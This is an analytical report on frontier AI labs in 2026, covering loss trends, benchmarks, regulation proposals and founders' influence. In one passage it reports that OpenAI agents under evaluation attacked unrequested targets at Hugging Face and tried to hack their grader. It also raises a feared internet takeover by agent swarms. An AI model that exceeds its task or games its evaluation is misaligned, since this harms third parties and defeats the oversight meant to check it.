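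Some differences between the labs have lasted. DeepMind still builds specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, and its Genie models generate virtual worlds in which agents can practise. xAI relied on the scale of its Colossus supercomputer, and reported that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. DeepSeek specialised in efficiency, which made the final training run of its V3 model cheap. LeCun and Sutskever are still betting that the approach most labs share lacks something essential.

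### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which labs usually keep secret. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. He proposed perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a common measure for the industry, and accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

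OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The newest models therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of more than 45%, up from about 37% for GPT-3.5.

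Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

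The figures also show that people who thought pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI for a while. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

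One possible explanation for the renewed speed-up is that AI had begun to improve its own training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default should be a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research and use chips it already had. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a third possibility, that the shape of the curve is an accident of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test sample was small.

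The simpler explanation fits the other evidence better. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and its speed-up in 2026 is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That would make sense if OpenAI was catching up after a delay of its own, though AI could still have helped it catch up.

OpenAI's lower loss has not produced a matching jump in measured ability. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break from its trend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from thinking for longer, which means producing more tokens. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mostly in how much they gained from longer thinking, and its newer ones more in their underlying predictions.

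Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study, warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) against relying on loss, because it doesn't capture reinforcement learning at all. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capabilities index and o3 scored 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, at equal loss, open-weight reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall. So a large part of recent progress has come from something other than better prediction of text.

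### ARC-AGI-3 and the sceptics

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player into small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal, so memorised facts help little. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
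| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Constantin (2026) gives the September scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and Mowshowitz reported the standard scores for November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,000 and that the standard harness lets a model keep notes as it plays.

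Constantin's title is fair about the last 37 points, but with the standard harness alone, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. Good design around a model clearly still matters. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a small team, Tufa Labs, won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

In its notes on one game, GPT-6 Astra recorded which way a hub was facing and how long each mechanism was, then worked out what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, felt vindicated because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he had expected them to come from a different kind of system than a language model. He doubts that the result proves AGI, and expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer.

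Several sceptical predictions have now failed. The prediction that pretraining would stop improving was wrong, although Sutskever's version is harder to judge. He said only that the field needed new ideas, and OpenAI has not published how much of the 2026 improvement came from ideas and how much from additional computation. Chatbots began answering LeCun's table example correctly within about a year. His argument about errors has also failed, since models now complete very long proofs that computers check line by line. Language models can also learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, which many people thought would need a different architecture.

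Other predictions remain untested. The ARC games are small and exact, and every move has a clear effect. LeCun's claim is mainly about the physical world, which is continuous and messy, and whose mechanisms nobody can list in a few lines of notes. Current models also learn from images and video, so their success doesn't show that text alone would have been enough. Their success also doesn't show that a machine can learn a physical skill as quickly as a person. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and Sutskever and LeCun both think today's methods can't match that.

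Some evidence also supports Marcus's suspicion about checkable problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined when reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that the labs hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

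## What each lab thinks must happen for AI to turn out well

The leading labs now build AI in much the same way, but their leaders still disagree about what would make it safe. A lab's theory of victory is its account of what must happen for AI to turn out well and what part the lab will play. A complete theory would include the main danger, what would prevent it, what the lab will do, and what would make the plan fail.

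Labs seldom publish in one place everything they think must happen for AI to turn out well. They have most reason to leave out what would make their plan fail, because critics could later cite it and ask the company to stop. Much also depends on governments and competitors, whose behaviour no lab can promise. Sometimes the leaders don't know the answer themselves. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for powerful systems, but admitted it didn't yet know how to arrange this.

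The table below gives each lab's theory, pieced together from what the lab and its leaders have said and done. Italics mark inferences, and the labs or their leaders have stated the rest.

| Lab | Main danger | What averts it | The lab's own part | The plan fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People lose control of the future, or a few people hold all the power | Wide access, stronger public defences and agreed limits on superintelligence | Release models in steps, with safeguards | *A rival ignores the limits, or the strongest models stay private* |
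| Anthropic | AI escapes control, criminals misuse it or autocracies take the lead | Compulsory tests, a slower pace and a lead for democracies | Do safety research at the frontier and get rivals to copy its practices | Nobody can control very capable AI, *and other labs build it anyway* |
| Google DeepMind | Labs race ahead of their own understanding | Independent testing, then international standards | Build AGI responsibly and use it for science | *AGI arrives before the standards, or a major power rejects them* |
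| Meta | One company or government controls superintelligence | Everyone has a capable agent, so power stays divided | Offer agents for free and publish some models | Harmful uses emerge, *or the agents share a hidden fault* |
| Mistral | Europe depends on suppliers that can cut it off | European models, data centres and public orders | Train models that customers can run themselves | *Its models fall too far behind to replace the ones Europe loses* |
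| xAI | AI learns to lie, or the wrong people control it | AI that seeks the truth and finds people interesting | Build that AI | *Curiosity doesn't lead an AI to protect people* |

Mensch doesn't believe in AGI, so Mistral's plan addresses a different kind of problem from the catastrophes that worry Amodei or Musk. The plan could succeed completely without doing anything to prevent them.

Any lab that cites safety as a reason to exist must also assume, as Amodei does, that the danger of AI depends on how people build it. In November 2026, Amodei rejected the alternative view that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

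### Spreading AI or containing it

The main disagreement is over whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it. Zuckerberg and Huang fear a small group of gatekeepers, as Axios describes it, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Altman has tried to hold both positions. He and Pachocki wrote that a future with widely distributed power is safer, because more people can then help build defences. But Altman has also talked to the White House about tools for slowing AI development, and he wants the government to control those tools.

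Which side is right depends largely on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab gives a model only to vetted users, but one person who wants to commit mass murder still gets it and has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the lab gives the model to everyone, 100 such people have it. If each has the same 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Wide access would have to improve defences enough to cut each attacker's chance to about 0.01% to bring the total risk back to 1%.

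That may be possible in computer security, where one repair can protect millions of machines. It is harder to imagine in biology. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological attackers may have a strong advantage and that the worst outcomes could be far more severe. Zuckerberg expects controls on physical materials to help. Nobody has measured how many more attackers wide access would create or how much it would improve defences, so the choice between spreading AI and containing it rests on guesses.

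The attack on Hugging Face in July supports arguments both for spreading AI and for containing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. This happened during an OpenAI security evaluation, so keeping the model's weights secret had not contained the model. Hugging Face then turned to an open Chinese model because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence, according to a Fortune headline in Kahn (2026), *A FINRA for AI?*. Hugging Face could use an open model to defend itself, but the next such swarm might be running on downloaded weights.

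Containment also has to last long enough to be useful. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis warned in July that within 18 months open models could have today's dangerous hacking abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear capabilities. The best open models are only three or four months behind the best public closed models, so withholding weights gives defenders little time unless governments also slow the developers who are catching up. Amodei's plan relies so heavily on restricting chips for this reason.

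### Three plans for regulation

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 without an established procedure. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 partly to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published plans for overseeing AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. Amodei modelled his on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis chose FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, and Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency.

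| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US government, after an outside test | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| When the rules bind | From the start | After a voluntary period, once the tests have proved reliable | When a country or company seeks certification |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above a threshold of training computation | Developers of models above certain benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | Countries as well as companies |
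| What happens to those who fail | The government can block or reverse a release | They can't deploy the model in the US, once the rules bind | They lose access to frontier models and markets |

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified outsider would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a government-licensed private organisation. Amodei had previously supported only laws requiring labs to disclose their safety practices, because he thought detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He says he learned from Anthropic's own policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the effort. By mid-2026 he thought Claude Mythos had made the risks clear enough to regulate.

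Amodei would limit the government's power to those four risks and add protection against political favouritism. Anthropic was in court at the time, arguing that the same government had punished it unlawfully. His willingness to let that government block Anthropic's products is some evidence that he is sincere, although the rules would also restrain competitors.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that labs hand over models for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, which would be much stricter. Testers would look for dangerous knowledge, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. They would eventually write their own secret tests, so that labs couldn't train models to pass them. Hassabis wants the reviewing body's board to have a majority of independent members, and says the body could coordinate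 a slowdown among the labs if necessary.

Thirty days is enough for many automated tests but probably too short for a laboratory trial of biological risk like the one Anthropic supported.

The two ways of deciding which models to regulate would cover different developers. Amodei's threshold gives early warning because a lab knows before training starts how much computation it will use, but it could miss an efficient lab such as DeepSeek. Hassabis's benchmarks would identify a capable model however little computation was used to train it, though only after the model existed.

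Altman's forum is the most ambitious of the three because it would also certify countries. But the comparison with nuclear power is awkward because inspectors can count fuel rods more easily than copies of a model's weights, which fit on a few hard drives.

Amodei's and Hassabis's plans can at most stop a model's release, but a model can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A lab could also obey either plan's rule and still use an unapproved model to build the next one.

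### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Axios notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder, and that critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

Hassabis's answer is to exempt every model below the frontier and give open-source representatives seats on the board. Amodei's proposal likewise covers only models that take a great deal of computation. These exemptions would protect most small companies. A start-up would lose its exemption when its model became good enough to threaten the leaders, but by then it would probably have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and could afford a test. Developers of open models have a stronger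 complaint, because however much they spend, their models may fail a test that assumes someone will remove the safeguards.

The opposite worry is that the rules would be too weak. Kahn reports that FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, has a poor reputation for policing the firms that pay for it. A former head of enforcement there said its fines were so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 deserved the label. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research group, wanted a clear timetable for making the voluntary reviews Hassabis proposed compulsory.

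The lab leaders took a similar standards proposal to the G7 summit in June. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Brookings, which discloses donations from Google and Meta, called the proposal "obviously self-serving" but worth accepting if it added real penalties and involved governments and civil society. It pointed to the international rules on money laundering, which countries follow largely because financial markets shun blacklisted countries.

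Karpf's (2026) simpler objection to Amodei, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is that the leading company shouldn't decide how fast everyone develops AI. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic set the rules, but a weaker one against the agency Amodei proposes, which would take that decision away from Anthropic. Amodei himself doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to either companies or governments.

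### From testing models to limiting them

On 28 July, frontier-lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask for a slowdown yet, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign. The petition had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, when Willison listed Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever among the signers.

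Amodei went further in September and called for the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly trained agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but Soares argued at the time that existing models could keep researchers busy for years. Amodei now says an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

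His plan has three steps. First, labs would let outside evaluators work inside them and check whether they keep their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

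Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would need the government's help to be legal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

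A company can decide by itself to slow down, and even say it hopes others will follow. The subscribers would have to show that the leaders had made an agreement, not just reached the same opinion. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

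On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

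OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or equivalently by the loss that Pachocki had published eight days earlier. A METR employee quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase* preferred this to limiting computing power because it also counts improvements in training methods.

Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The first limit would need to be set soon. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress, a lab at 0.76 would reach a hypothetical limit of 0.70 in less than five months.

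Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures but thought loss would make a poor limit by itself. Each lab tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the numbers. A lab could also game the measure by choosing test code that is harder to predict, which would make its model look weaker and leave it room to keep training.

Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on loss would restrict only pretraining, so labs would do more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model can sometimes earn its rewards by cheating, much as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack their grader. A limit that discouraged better prediction and encouraged more reinforcement learning could therefore make AI less safe. His answer includes placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which OpenAI's proposal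 does not mention.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since a limit on loss might suit some labs better than others. But his objection follows from how the measure works, and the nearly equal losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support it.

### If one lab or country refuses

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, tried to get companies and governments to make common promises. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), they declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,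 2026).

Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signers. The Dutch government's list the next day, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), had nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes that the Call remains open to new signers, but one company, Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists, while the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot are on neither.

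Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta and xAI had joined Amodei, Brockman, Huang and President Trump in signing a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) identifies no way to enforce it. So the companies missing from Paris don't reject outside checks altogether. They may have objected to the wording or to foreign oversight, or preferred to follow Washington. The Paris declaration demanded little, but it still could not bring together all the leading labs and the two leading countries.

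Amodei's agency would not need Google's or Meta's consent, because a US law would bind every lab that released models in the country. It would need the approval of Congress and probably of the president, who opposes legislation. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that they may face resistance from the White House. If China refuses, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to outsiders. The Netherlands and Japan, which signed in Paris, make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips, but a coalition without the United States would lack most of the frontier labs.

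During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a lab that refused review could release its model up to 30 days earlier than one that took part, a large advantage when the leading labs are often only a few months apart. Once the reviews became compulsory, a lab that refused would lose its American customers. This would hurt OpenAI or Google badly, but not a Chinese lab that publishes its weights abroad, where a hacker could still download them. Kahn points out that the penalty also wouldn't stop a government from building a military model.

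Altman's forum relies on countries wanting access to American models. They want it less if a free Chinese model is only a few months behind. The June cut-off showed that losing access can still hurt, but it also gave Europe a reason to depend less on American models, which would weaken American leverage.

Limits on superintelligence depend most heavily on everyone taking part, because one lab that kept going could overtake all those that stopped. OpenAI says that pausing its top models in September hurt it competitively, and it argues for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Even a lab willing to stop would need to know that the others had stopped. Amodei's embedded evaluators could confirm this at companies that let them in, but he admits that checking an authoritarian government's compliance would be much harder.

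Zuckerberg's plan doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement, but it fails if one lab gets far ahead through AI self-improvement. Musk's plan has a similar problem, because a truth-seeking AI can't protect people from a more powerful AI with different values.

Mistral is the best prepared for a refusal of access to AI, because its customers would still have models they could run themselves. But those models would do little to protect them if an American or Chinese lab lost control of its AI.

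## Founders' beliefs against market forces as the cause

Every lab's plan for making AI turn out well includes a useful role for that lab. We would expect this whether founders build companies around their beliefs or choose beliefs to fit their companies.

### What each explanation predicts

When DeepMind and OpenAI started, nobody knew how to build AGI, who would pay for it or what the law would allow. The founders couldn't learn from the market what to do, so they had to rely on their own ideas about the future. If those ideas explain the labs' strategies, labs with similar money, staff and customers should behave differently from one another, in ways that match what their founders said earlier, and the founders' choices should sometimes lose them money.

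The market explanation starts from the cost of chips. Only investors, customers or a rich parent company can pay for enough of them, so a founder who ignores these funders will eventually have to stop. If this explanation is right, a lab's market position should predict its conduct, whoever runs it. Leading labs should keep their weights secret because they have something to sell, while trailing labs should publish theirs to get attention. Firms that sell to other companies should advertise safety, and labs should grow more alike as they compete for the same customers.

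Founders' beliefs and market forces can each easily be used to explain too much, and rivalry is another possible cause. The IEEE Micro *Book review* of Mallaby's history describes the lab leaders as fiercely competitive people whose desire to win for its own sake often drives events. That desire is different from a worldview or a search for profit, though it can look like either.

### What studies of ordinary companies found

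Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much a company's leaders matter. In the 1960s the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features of the time when they were founded. He wrote in *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (reprinted in 2010) that the history of a type of organisation determines part of its present structure.

Stinchcombe's argument is more about the founding period than the founder. DeepMind started in 2010, when there was hardly any general AI to sell, and it still does a lot of science. Mistral and xAI started in 2023, and each released a model within months. Perhaps anyone starting a lab in either year would have done much the same, though DeepSeek also started in 2023 and Liang put research before products.

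In 1984, Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason gave executives a larger role, arguing that no executive can take in everything about a complicated situation, so each notices part of it and interprets that part through past experience and personal values. Later studies found that these personal differences matter more where executives have more freedom. Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory* reports that top managers' traits affected strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas, and that chief executives affected performance more in the United States than in Japan. Overworked executives also rely more on their old habits. Leaders should therefore matter a great deal at American AI labs.

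Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* is a mathematical theory of how small differences between managers can produce very different companies. In a complex business, managers give their limited attention to what they already know best, which widens those differences. DeepMind's early preference for reinforcement learning over language models looks much like this pattern.

Such theories are hard to test because a boss's effect is usually hard to separate from the company's. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tried to separate the two by following managers who changed employers. If a manager raises dividends at a steel company and then at a toy company, the manager may be the reason. They found just over 500 senior managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. The sample covered about 600 firms.

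They first predicted each firm's decisions from its usual behaviour, the year and its financial condition. They then added the identities of the managers, which explained on average a little over four percentage points more of the variation, though the increase differed by decision. The share explained rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions and from 78% to 83% for research spending.

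Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that those results don't show that managers caused the decisions, because boards don't hire at random. A board that has already decided to buy other companies may look for someone who likes acquisitions. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by studying departures the board had not chosen, such as deaths. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures. The changes were unusually large only when the departure was connected with the firm's own circumstances, which suggests that boards often pick the new strategy along with the new boss.

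In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) found a more basic problem when they tried to repeat the 2003 study. Their results were generally weaker. They then assigned managers at random to firms where they had never worked, and these made-up careers explained about as much as the real ones. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from the statistical method.

A similar dispute concerns profits. In 2014 Markus Fitza found that 17.7% of the variation in firms' profitability was associated with who was chief executive. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, the figure was still 13.3% on average. Executives serve for only a few years, so some will have better or worse results than their firm's average by luck alone, and the method attributes the difference to them. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished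 from chance.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, replied that Fitza should have adjusted for the number of executives. With that adjustment, they found a CEO effect of 13% in real profits and none in random ones. A method designed for executives grouped within firms gave about 22% for real profits and 0.1% for random ones. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the effect was still mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. He has a point that luck in business doesn't behave like a series of separate random numbers, since one lucky contract can raise profits for years.

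This research doesn't settle how much founders' beliefs shaped the AI labs' strategies. Profit is a poor measure of a founder's influence, because a founder can impose an unusual strategy and earn an ordinary return. Studies that follow managers between firms also miss most founders, because they can't separate a person's effect from the company's if that person never leaves. They would attribute all of Zuckerberg's influence on Meta to the company itself.

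### The Stanford study of start-ups

In 1994, Stanford researchers began following young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked founders whether they had a model in mind when they started, and sorted the answers by how the founders meant to keep, choose and supervise staff. *Commitment Counts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 31% of 167 companies began with an "engineering" model, in which they offered challenging work, hired for specific skills and relied on colleagues to supervise one another. Another 7% began with a "commitment" model, in which they relied on emotional bonds and hired people who would fit in. Nearly half matched none of the five basic types.

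*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an early paper on 100 of the companies, found that the founder's model shaped which personnel policies a company adopted and how soon it hired a personnel manager. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) later compared founders' models with those of the chief executives in office when the research team visited. The two matched at 94 of 156 firms, although another count in the same paper suggests that only about half had kept the founder's model unchanged.

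The founder's model also predicted how much administration a company had later, while the current chief executive's model did not. This makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the company they ended up with, because if people were rationalising, the current chief executive's answers should have fitted the company better.

Changing the model roughly tripled a firm's risk of failure, while bringing in an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference. Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school, adds that firms that changed had stock valuations nearly six times lower in the long run. But some founders told the researchers they changed their model under pressure from investors when money was short. A firm in that position is already more likely to fail, so the change may have been partly a result of its financial trouble.

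Of these studies, this one most strongly supports the view that founders matter, but it concerns how companies treat employees. Founders' ideas about publishing model weights may not last as long, because staff join a company partly for its way of working and may leave if it changes, while many customers will hardly notice a new licence.

### People who left the same lab

Departures from AI labs are something like a natural experiment. Two people who leave the same lab have similar technical knowledge and know many of the same investors, so if they start very different companies, skill and access to money don't explain the difference well.

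The clearest comparison is between Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Both were senior figures at OpenAI who left in 2024, about four months apart, and raised billions of dollars before they had a product. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab began offering a tool in October 2025 that lets customers adapt open models. The market evidently could support both plans, so the founders' preferences probably decided which one each pursued.

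The split between OpenAI and Anthropic is more famous but harder to interpret. People who leave over a disagreement will naturally build something different, so the comparison exaggerates how much beliefs vary among AI leaders in general. A new company also has a commercial reason to differ from an established one. In 2021, a second OpenAI would have struggled to attract staff or investors, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety gave them a reason to choose it.

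The two companies became more alike as they grew, which fits the market explanation. Both now keep their best models closed, earn money from coding agents and publish frameworks for dangerous capabilities, and both delayed their own models in 2026. But they still differed when the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. Axios reports that rivals "swooped in" and accepted the terms, and that Google agreed to let the department use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon offered several large labs similar terms and only Anthropic turned them down, which is hard to explain by market position alone.

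Mistral is weaker evidence that founders' beliefs shaped strategy. Two of its founders came from the Meta team that built LLaMA, and they continued to publish model weights after they left. But Meta and Mistral each later kept a top model closed, despite having different owners and customers.

### What ChatGPT changed

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the other natural experiment, because it changed every lab's market at once. Founders don't usually revise their whole view of AI in a few weeks, so if the labs all changed course quickly, the market is the more likely cause.

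| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | Managers declared a "code red" over the threat to search |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announced its chatbot, Bard |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta | Offered LLaMA to approved researchers |
| 27 February 2023 | Meta | Zuckerberg set up a group to put generative AI into Meta's products |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Began selling access to Claude |
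| 21 March 2023 | Google | Opened Bard to the public in the US and Britain |
| 20 April 2023 | Google | Announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta | Released Llama 2 free to most businesses |

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest example of market pressure changing a lab's strategy. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations, partly because a chatbot that invents facts could damage a search engine's reputation. That problem remained in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's Bard showed it making a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still launched Bard the following month. The risk of waiting had changed much more than Google's leaders' beliefs about chatbots.

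Anthropic's case is less clear because its largest investor collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which with its sister firm had invested about $500 million, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. By early 2023 Anthropic needed new backers, and a product would help attract them, so it would probably have needed to sell something soon even without ChatGPT.

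Meta had less to lose from releasing a model. It had already offered researchers the weights of a large model called OPT in May 2022, and it released LLaMA in the same way. In mid-November 2022 it also put up a public demonstration of Galactica, a science model, but withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. ChatGPT gave Meta a reason to move faster and, by July 2023, to seek business users as well.

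Google, Anthropic and Meta all released models within four months, each in a way that fit its earlier practice. Google put a chatbot on its own website, Anthropic sold access to a model it kept under its own control, and Meta handed out its model's weights. Market pressure seems to have determined the timing, but the form of each release depended more on habit and belief, as well as on how the company made money. Google and Meta both earned most of their money from advertising, but Google also had a search engine to defend and a cloud business through which it could sell models.

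### Who can overrule a founder

A founder's beliefs can't shape a company's strategy for long if someone else can change that strategy. Among the leaders of the top American labs, Zuckerberg has the firmest legal control, holding about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares. In 2022 Meta's virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion, and the company's share price fell by nearly two-thirds. One investor published a letter asking him to spend far less on virtual reality. Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs, but the division lost more the next year.

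Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta lets him pursue an unpopular belief at enormous expense. He can also drop a belief whenever he likes, so control alone is weak evidence that he acts from conviction. Meta closed its models and then partly reopened them, and nobody forced him to do either.

Hassabis has much less freedom, because Google owns DeepMind outright and in 2021 ended the talks about its independence. The IEEE Micro *Book review* contrasts DeepMind's scientific mission with Google's customer-focused one. Hassabis has gained influence inside Google since 2023 as head of the combined lab, but he runs it for a company that needs products.

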